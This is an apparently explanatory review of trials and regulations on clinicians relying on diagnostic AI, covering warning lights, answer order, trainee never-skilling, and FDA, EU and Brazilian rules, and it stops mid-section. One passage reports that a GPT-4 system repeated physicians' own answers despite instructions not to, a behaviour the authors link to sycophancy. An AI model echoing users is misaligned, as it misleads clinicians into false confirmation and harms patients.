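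One cue told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The other was a coloured light for the recommendation on that particular case. The trial's registry record at ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers set the lights. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

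- red: below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange: at or above its usual accuracy, but below 100%
- green: 100%

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The marking scheme, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, again awarded up to 18 points for the top diagnosis. If the maximum score was again 30 points and the whole gain came from the top diagnosis, the cues led to about one more correct top diagnosis in every eight cases. The confidence interval also includes a trivial benefit.

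The second trial used a newer model and different physicians, and both of its groups saw errors, so its result does not mean that the cues recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. It also tested the two cues together. The light is more likely than the general accuracy figure to have helped physicians catch particular errors, because that figure is the same for good and bad advice. The overall score does not show how much of the gain came from the three flawed cases and how much from greater confidence in correct advice.

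The lights may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. When a researcher inserts a mistake into a recommendation, other language models can compare it with their own answers, which have no particular reason to contain the same mistake. But the raters may share a model's own mistakes, because GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters of its own advice and models trained on similar text may fail on the same cases. If all three share a mistake, the physician sees a reassuring light beside wrong advice.

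It therefore matters whether the tool and its checker tend to be wrong on the same cases, as it does for mammography software and its readers. To test the lights fairly, researchers would need to collect cases that the model got wrong by itself and count how many got a red light. They would also need to count red lights on correct advice, since too many false alarms would teach physicians to ignore the lights.

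Even so, the follow-up is a better test of a safeguard than the first trial. All its participants had AI training and only one randomly assigned group received the warning cues, so the cues are the most likely reason for the difference. The follow-up provides better evidence for adding these cues to training than either trial does for training itself.

### AI before or after the physician's own diagnosis

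Another possible safeguard is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this with showing them the advice first. They gave 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both. They also reminded the physicians that the system could make mistakes.

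In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's opinion first. In the other, 43 physicians answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI, in either order, than with conventional resources. Those who saw the AI first scored three points higher than those who saw it second, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

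The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, not from a separate group. Part of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The scores also can't be compared with those from Lahore, because the final diagnosis earned only two of 19 points. A physician who reasoned well but reached the wrong diagnosis would still have scored well.

The harm in Everett and colleagues' trial came from the AI's ordinary output, because the researchers planted no errors in it. Among physicians who saw the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, 11 of them by one point out of four. Physicians' years of experience made no significant difference to the results.

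The order in which physicians see opinions affects how closely they check the AI's advice, as well as their average scores. The Columbia study found that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Deference should raise the average when the AI scores 87% and physicians working without it score 75%, but it would do more harm in cases where the AI is wrong. Everett's averages do not separate those cases.

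Asking the physician to answer first creates a different problem, because the AI may repeat the physician's answers, which participants pasted into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had instructed the system to disregard the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues link this overlap to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

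An AI's second opinion is less useful when the physician's opinion has influenced it. The physician and the tool are then more likely to both be wrong, and a physician who starts with a mistaken diagnosis may take the AI's agreement as confirmation. A system could avoid this by withholding the physician's answers from the model until the model had produced its own list. The physician would still have to think independently first, and so would be better placed to notice an error.

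Everett's improvement over Goh's trial is also relevant to the value of instruction. The two trials used the same cases and marking scheme, but access to ordinary GPT-4 brought no significant gain in Goh's trial, while the customised system brought gains of seven to ten points in Everett's. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system. However, only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial, so practice with the technology could explain some of the gain.

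### Newer models and rarer errors

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are all older than the models now in use. Libero.it's *L'AI ora è più precisa in alcune diagnosi rispetto ai medici* describes a study of 76 real emergency patients in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 67% at triage, against 55% and 50% for two physicians. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) reports that a more recent Microsoft system was more accurate than general practitioners in simulated cases and ordered cheaper tests. Google is testing its diagnostic system, AMIE, in real consultations.

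The rarer a model's errors, the less often a physician should overrule it. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 75% of cases, and their errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 85% of the time, the physician is right in 35% of the cases where exactly one of them is. If the model is right 99% of the time, that share falls to 3%, and a physician who often overruled it would mostly replace correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Branda told LaPresse that distrust is a professional skill, but distrusting such a model would harm patients unless physicians could direct their distrust at the right cases.

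As with electrocardiogram software, a more accurate model could reduce the total harm even if physicians became less critical of it. But each check of its advice would also be less likely to find an error. If a five-minute check catches half of all errors, a physician using the model that is right 85% of the time catches one error for every 13 checks, or about 67 minutes of work. With a model that is right 99% of the time, catching one error takes 200 checks, or nearly 17 hours. Physicians who find almost nothing will probably check less, and they will see too few errors to learn what the remaining ones look like. A trial in which half of the advice is wrong cannot show how they will behave then. With errors in one case out of 100, only about 6% of physicians would see one in a six-case session.

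The remaining errors may also be hard to recognise. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a 2026 study in which language models were good at naming a final diagnosis from complete information but struggled at the start of a case, when little was known. Physicians also have little information then to check the advice against. The trials in Lahore and the United States skipped this stage by giving physicians the history, examination and test results in writing.

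*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes one of the few randomised experiments in which physicians saw AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. A wrong suggestion at that stage could affect which questions the physician asks, so the evidence needed to correct it might never be recorded.

Fewer wrong diagnoses would not necessarily mean fewer false alarms, and none of these trials measured how often advice leads physicians to investigate healthy people. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study that gave 200 clinical notes to 20 language models. The physicians had ordered no diagnostic tests in about two thirds of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those. The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for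 the physicians'. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out, so a physician who rejected every extra test would lose some useful ones.

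## Students and residents who learn with AI assistance

The physicians in the Lahore trials were already qualified when they took their AI course, but many students now use AI while still learning medicine. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian study in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments. Use alone doesn't show that their reasoning has suffered, but the worry is never-skilling, in which students don't learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, argues that schools are more to blame for this than students, because a school that lets students advance on results they could only achieve with AI may graduate people who can't practise without it.

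Researchers have to measure never-skilling by comparing trainees who have always had AI with trainees who learned without it, and the two groups may also differ in ability, teaching or the patients they see. Never-skilling may also be harder to reverse than deskilling, because an endoscopist who has stopped searching carefully can return to an old habit, while a resident who never learned to search carefully would have to learn it for the first time.

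In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) recall similar fears about calculators in schools in the 1960s. Those fears proved unfounded because schools protected basic skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. Ong and colleagues doubt that the comparison is fully reassuring, because AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which are central to a doctor's expertise.

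Studies of learners can measure how well they diagnose with the tool, how well they diagnose without it, or how often they notice its errors. Only a test without the tool, taken after a period of learning with it, can show whether relying on it kept learners from developing the skill (never-skilling). A resident who copied a tool that is right in 90% of cases would score 90% on a test taken with it, no matter how poorly they diagnose alone. Trainee endoscopists' improved performance while using detection software therefore doesn't show what they have learned.

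### Students given good and bad advice

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students, who had not yet started clinical placements, a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 less accurate, and 94 stayed the same.

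The students who had done worst before consulting the chatbot gained the most. They also had the most room to improve, and some might have improved on a second attempt even without AI. Because every student used the chatbot, the study can't separate its effect from these other explanations.

Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot was right to call the chatbot influential, even if the new ranking was worse. A better test would be to ask students which of their changes they thought were improvements.

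In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) controlled whether the advice was correct. They randomly assigned 111 students who had not begun major clinical rotations to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated ones, and the third saw plausible but misleading ones. The results in this table come from a news report, Solan's *Study* (2026).

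| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The students without explanations were probably guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would produce 20% correct answers and put a quarter of the wrong answers on any given wrong option, which is almost exactly what happened. The misleading explanations therefore mostly gave a wrong answer to students who had no answer of their own, and can't have overturned much knowledge.

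Students given misleading explanations chose the option the explanation promoted on about 64% of all questions, while those given correct explanations chose the right option on only 23%. Teng and colleagues conclude that falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them, but that conclusion depends on the two sets of explanations being equally direct. If they were, students should have followed both about equally often, so the correct explanations may have been less explicit about the answer.

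Correct and misleading explanations both made students more confident. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not have used their own doubts to judge when to ask for help.

In another randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. They must have been right in some cases that the model got wrong, so students can correct at least some of a model's errors. This may be easier when the errors are the model's own than when researchers have written them to persuade.

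### Trainees and trained clinicians in an autism study

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, compared 10 medical students and trainees with 11 clinicians who had completed their training. The researchers' software, ADIS, underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Each participant read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The researchers included two cases on which the software was wrong.

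| Correct decisions | Trainees | Trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| With the software, suggestion right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| With the software, suggestion wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise protects clinicians from automation bias but can also lead them to disregard good suggestions. The experts in the Barrett's oesophagus and skin cancer experiments behaved similarly. But Leroy and colleagues' evidence is very limited. Only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, and only four of those decisions were correct. Trained clinicians made all four, which would happen about 7% of the time if training made no difference. Trained clinicians were also less accurate with correct suggestions than without the software, but the difference amounts to about two decisions.

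In one of the two cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Both trainees who saw this case with the software got it wrong, whereas three of the four who saw it without the software got it right. This looks like automation bias, because the record contained evidence against the software's suggestion. But both trained clinicians who read the same case without the software also got it wrong, so the case is weak evidence about whether training helps.

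The software also raised trainees' average confidence from 0.70 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, although their overall accuracy was no higher. Trained clinicians' confidence barely changed.

### Why an explanation can help a physician and mislead a beginner

The largest of these experiments tested whether different kinds of explanation suit different users. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which is the source of the figures below. According to Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

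In the first part, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
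| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, so they seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them judge when to. Following this AI more was a good strategy on average. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the explanation would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time, but the people it misled would still be worse off.

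In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of a wide range of skin conditions. Without AI, they put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient.

However, the physicians got few answers right without the AI, so its wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have deferred to the AI without becoming less accurate. The lay people started from about 70% accuracy, on a different and easier task, so wrong predictions could lower their scores far more.

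Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same task. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But this label partly reflects skill. Someone with an unaided accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI would get two cases in a row wrong 78% of the time, and would count as deferential if those were the cases the AI got wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate without AI. The study's evidence that training protects people is therefore weaker than it first appears, though it agrees with several of the imaging experiments.

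In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu offers a plausible reason why the same explanation might affect experts and beginners differently. He says clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. For example, the AI in the experiment mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its written explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A doctor who has seen many of these can discount the sign, but a beginner who knows only the rule will think the explanation confirms the diagnosis.

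Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the other formats did. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without AI. Knowing better when they are likely to be right could help physicians decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

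### Whether AI can teach residents

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure how AI affects residents at different stages of training. Eight radiology residents in Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, scored lung damage from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with an AI they could consult by pressing a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always visible. When consulting the AI was optional, they did so 70% of the time.

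The residents made significantly smaller errors with AI. Easier X-rays don't explain this, because experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the sets the residents read with AI than on the set they read without it. The residents also agreed with each other more, and their agreement coefficient was 0.81 when the AI was always visible and 0.67 without it (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement is weaker evidence of learning, since people who copy the same source will agree even when it is wrong.

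Savardi and colleagues also looked at how residents responded to the AI's mistakes. Expert radiologists considered an error of up to two points acceptable. When the AI was off by slightly more than that, the residents' errors grew almost point for point with the AI's. When it was off by more than three points, they followed it less closely, but their errors still averaged 2.75 to 2.88 points. They seem to have noticed large mistakes more readily than moderate ones.

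The researchers call this resistance to "deskilling", but it measures whether residents notice errors. They did not test whether using the AI changed how well residents later scored X-rays on their own.

A test of whether residents notice AI errors can miss some of the AI's influence if it scores only how they classify the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI.

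The main studies of learners measured the following outcomes:

| | With the tool | When the tool was wrong | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayden and colleagues | Yes | No separate result | Same case, before AI |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Separate group |
| Leroy and colleagues | Yes | Yes, ten decisions | Different cases |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Same images |
| Savardi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Different images |

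None of these studies tested unaided performance after a period of learning with AI, so none measured never-skilling.

Some trials have tested AI as a teaching aid. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, average scores were 38 for residents who had studied alone, 52 for those who had used software, and 54 for those taught in person by an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes two trials with medical students. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at identifying hip fractures, and those with low initial scores improved the most. In the other, students practised on only 15 chest X-rays with a less accurate AI, and did not differ significantly from a control group.

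These results suggest that AI can help teach a narrow visual skill, given enough practice and an accurate tool. They would be strong evidence against never-skilling only if the learners could still perform the skill months later without the software. The setting also matters, because software used in a lesson can give feedback after the learner has attempted an answer, while on a busy ward it may supply the answer before the resident has tried.

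### Teaching proposals and their evidence

The most common proposal is for learners to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, volunteers missed fewer cancers when they searched first. In the American trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no clear difference to physicians' overall scores. Xu and colleagues also found no difference in final accuracy, but among physicians given written explanations, seeing the AI's output first raised the share who were deferential to it by 19 percentage points.

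Committing to a diagnosis before consulting AI might still help learners even if it doesn't improve that diagnosis, because they practise the reasoning that the AI would otherwise do. None of these experiments tested whether this makes people better diagnosticians. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice told interviewers that they commonly formed their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but the study did not test their performance.

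AI can also reassure trainees who have already given their own answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms first without AI and then with it. They changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings, and their confidence changed in 19.2%, usually rising. The study had no group that reread the mammograms without AI, so it can't show how much of the added confidence came from the AI.

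Another proposal is to teach learners about AI's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Warning them that the AI could err reduced the bias they picked up from it. This is relevant to what Ong and colleagues call "mis-skilling", when learners acquire wrong habits, but the task required no medical knowledge. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such teaching with practice cases and a faculty-led discussion. In their own study, 26 students got worse even after a lecture on AI's limits, but there was no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so the results don't establish whether it helped.

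Supervision by experienced clinicians might also make AI safer for learners. Ong and colleagues describe a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of supervised clinical work with AI. Students who engaged more with AI later reported greater AI literacy, which predicted higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision could explain why these students seemed to benefit while those in Teng's study did not. However, Xin and colleagues relied on students' own reports and did not measure diagnostic performance.

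Other proposals would protect practice without AI. *Reflection*, a commentary on postgraduate training, suggests using the time that AI saves on administration for more bedside teaching. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites advice that ultrasound courses keep teaching unaided scanning while adding instruction about AI. It also notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform these scans. Testing trainees without AI has a simpler justification, because it would show whether they can work without the tool, whatever the cause of any weakness.

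*Radiology AI training and assessment* lists as an open question whether residents should have AI from the beginning of their training. A trial could randomly assign some residents to start using AI in their first year and others in their third. Researchers could test everyone without AI just before the second group received it, then test both groups again a year later. The first test would show whether early access had held residents back, and the second whether they had caught up. If the second test included cases with wrong AI advice, it would also show whether residents who had first learned without AI were better at noticing its errors.

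## What regulators, courts and professional bodies require of the supervising clinician

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Brazil all treat the clinician as a safeguard against a diagnostic tool's mistakes. US law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. EU law requires developers to design AI systems that people can oversee, and Brazil's medical council holds the doctor responsible for every decision. Clinicians of all levels of experience have followed wrong advice in experiments, so it matters whether any of these rules requires evidence that clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

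### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much diagnostic software. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the waveform of an electrocardiogram.
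2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its developer intends it to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, software that reads mammograms, electrocardiograms or colonoscopy video remains a device even if its output is easy to check. The exemption mainly concerns software that works from written records and test results, which could include a language model that suggests diagnoses. A written diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image, so the law relies on independent review for some of the tools whose advice is hardest to check.

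The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data, and says developers may "in some cases" need to run usability tests. But the statute concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a developer could satisfy it without showing that clinicians actually review the advice or catch its errors.

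The FDA also largely assumes that the clinician has the necessary training. In one of its examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, and the FDA assumes that the intended user has enough time and training to understand the underlying guidelines. In the previous version of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), "health care professional" covers physicians, nurses, pharmacists and technologists, among others. These groups would not all be equally able to spot a wrong diagnosis.

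The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that the software, which it has not reviewed, is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first give notice and allow time for comment.

For software still regulated as a medical device, the FDA has often asked developers for reader studies, but the average results of these studies can hide extra misses among cases the software did not flag.

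### Automation bias in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made the January changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

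The 2022 and 2026 versions define automation bias in the same way but draw different consequences from it.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main place of automation bias | Criterion 3 (recommendations) | Criterion 4 (independent review) |
| A single recommendation | Software is a device | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Software is a device | FDA will not enforce device rules in some cases, such as long-term heart risk |
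| Advice on urgent decisions | Software is a device | Software is a device |

In 2022, the FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to accept a program's output without considering other information when it gives a single answer rather than a list. The 2026 discussion of automation bias omits this warning. A program may now give one diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and test results when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA's *Step 6*, an online guide for developers, still gives the stricter reading, under which any risk score for a specific disease fails the third criterion.

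The relaxation addresses a complaint in Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, which argued that adding unlikely options to a clear answer might do more harm than good. The evidence does not settle this, because the lists that helped the fellows in Brno always included the correct diagnosis.

The rule on urgent decisions has also drawn objections. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson argues that Congress never included such a test and that it is too restrictive for developers and physicians. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, notes that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute.

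That is weak evidence for a national policy, but many later experiments with clinicians have found the same bias. They also suggest that the FDA puts too much weight on time. Wrong advice lowered the Lahore physicians' scores even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case. A clinician with enough time to review a recommendation may still skip the review or reach the wrong conclusion.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

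The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. Article 14 requires developers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the system.

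Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires the system's design and instructions to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. Awareness is a weak standard, because people who know about automation bias can still show it, as Skitka's briefed students did.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify whether competence for a radiologist means holding a licence, having taken a course on the software, or being able to find cancers the software misses. It requires two people to verify a match from certain biometric identification systems, but it has no such rule for diagnosis.

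Developers must also test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. A regulator could read this as requiring tests with users. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch, and the technical standards that might set one are late.

### Weaker literacy duties and later dates

The Act originally required employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this duty in July 2026. Developers and organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of their training and experience, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators said that a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

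A hospital can therefore meet the duty by offering a suitable course, even if some doctors learn little from it. Requiring a certain level of AI literacy would not have guaranteed safer diagnosis either, since no trial has shown that teaching doctors about AI reduces the harm from its wrong advice.

The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26. For AI in medical devices, their start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, which the law firm CMS confirms. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026. Until August 2028, it is the only one of these duties that binds a hospital using diagnostic AI, although separate EU laws on medical devices already apply.

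Even then, many products may remain exempt from Article 14 for years. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could buy a mammography program in 2029 whose developer never had to design it for human oversight under the Act.

The European Commission may also limit Article 14 for products already covered by other EU law that gives equal or better protection, but it must specify any such limits by 2 August 2027. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could reduce the developer's duty to design for oversight but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to choose competent overseers. If the Commission accepted medical device law as equivalent, the effect on oversight would depend largely on whether that law requires evidence about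 how users respond to errors.

### Brazil's protection for doctors who disagree

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine sets ethical rules for the country's doctors. Its resolution on AI, CFM (2026), took effect in late August 2026, 180 days after publication. The Brazilian Medical Association's guide, *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (AMB, 2026), describes the resolution as the first Brazilian rule devoted entirely to AI in medicine.

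The Brazilian resolution gives doctors both protection and responsibility. Under Article 19, they may refuse to use an AI system or switch it off, and nobody may penalise them for rejecting its advice as long as they follow technical and ethical standards. Institutions must not impose targets or policies that dictate doctors' conduct. A Brazilian hospital that copied the MASAI trial's instruction to recall the women with the highest AI scores might therefore have to make it advisory.

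Doctors must also judge AI advice critically, keep up to date with its known limits and biases, and record its use in the patient's file. They remain fully responsible for their medical acts. The council protects them from undue blame for a failure caused entirely by the AI, but only if they can show that they used the system diligently and critically. A doctor who accepted a plausible but wrong diagnosis from the AI might find that hard to show.

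CFM also requires hospitals to classify each system's risk before using it. A medium-risk system supports important decisions without carrying them out. CFM acknowledges that such a system could lead to a bad decision, but rates the risk as moderate because it presumes that the doctor's intervention and other controls will prevent harm. That rating justifies lighter monitoring than a high-risk rating would.

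This reasoning is circular unless someone tests the presumption. Suppose two hospitals use a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases. If users at one hospital catch 80% of the errors, they act on wrong advice in 1% of cases. If users at the other catch only 20%, they do so in 4%, yet both hospitals could give the tool the same rating. The resolution does place tools that directly influence critical medical decisions in the high-risk category, with continuous monitoring and regular audits, so a hospital that applied it strictly could classify much diagnostic software as high-risk.

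A columnist for GZH, a Brazilian news site, argues that although the resolution gives doctors the right to disagree with a machine, they can learn to do so well only through practice, and the machine takes over some of that practice. The council can discipline doctors, but its resolution does not protect them from civil or criminal liability. A commentary by the law firm Machado Meyer, *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, questions whether the council has the authority to regulate the development and governance of AI.

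### How blame could raise false alarms

In American malpractice cases, juries may have to decide whether a doctor took reasonable care. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had overridden a correct AI flag and so missed the patient's condition. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist when there had been one reading, compared with 53% when there had been two. If half of the jurors judged each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 11 to 33 percentage points.

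The jurors' judgements give radiologists a reason to act on flags they doubt. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance that a flagged patient is sick is *p*. Acting on the flag is the cheaper choice for the radiologist when:

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 19 times as bad for the radiologist as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the probability of disease, *p*, is above 5%. If the fear of a lawsuit makes a miss 39 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 2.5%. A flag makes a miss worse for the radiologist because it leaves a record of a dismissed warning. A patient recalled because of a false flag is much less likely to sue than one whose disease was missed.

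In the invented screening example from the start of this reference, Group A's clinicians acted on 95% of correct flags and 20% of false ones. If fear of blame made them act on 98% of correct flags, with no change in their ability to tell correct flags from false ones, they would also act on about 33% of false ones. They would miss two or three fewer patients among the 10,000 screened and raise about 130 more false alarms.

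That might be a good tradeoff for a disease that kills quickly but a poor one for a slow-growing cancer. The pressure can also help. The British mammogram readers dismissed many correct prompts, and they would have caught more cancers if they had been more willing to act on them. But the radiologist's cutoff would depend on the risk of a lawsuit rather than on what is best for the patient.

The experiment measured jurors' opinions, so it does not show that radiologists would change their behaviour. Real jurors also hear from expert witnesses, and many claims never reach a jury. These figures do not show how jurors judge a miss when the AI had raised no flag. If jurors were more forgiving because the software had missed it too, radiologists would have less reason to search unflagged images carefully. Liability would then push radiologists towards the tool's answer whether or not it flagged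 an image, increasing omission errors as well as false alarms.

Because the figure was lower for two readings, a hospital might be able to protect its radiologists by having them read each image twice and keeping a record. But a second reading takes time, which many hospitals adopt AI to save. The second reading also reduces blame whether or not it catches more disease. Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors faulted the radiologist.

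### Dividing responsibility between physician and AI

The traditional approach is to make the clinician fully responsible for checking the decision-support tool. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether this improves diagnosis. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks.

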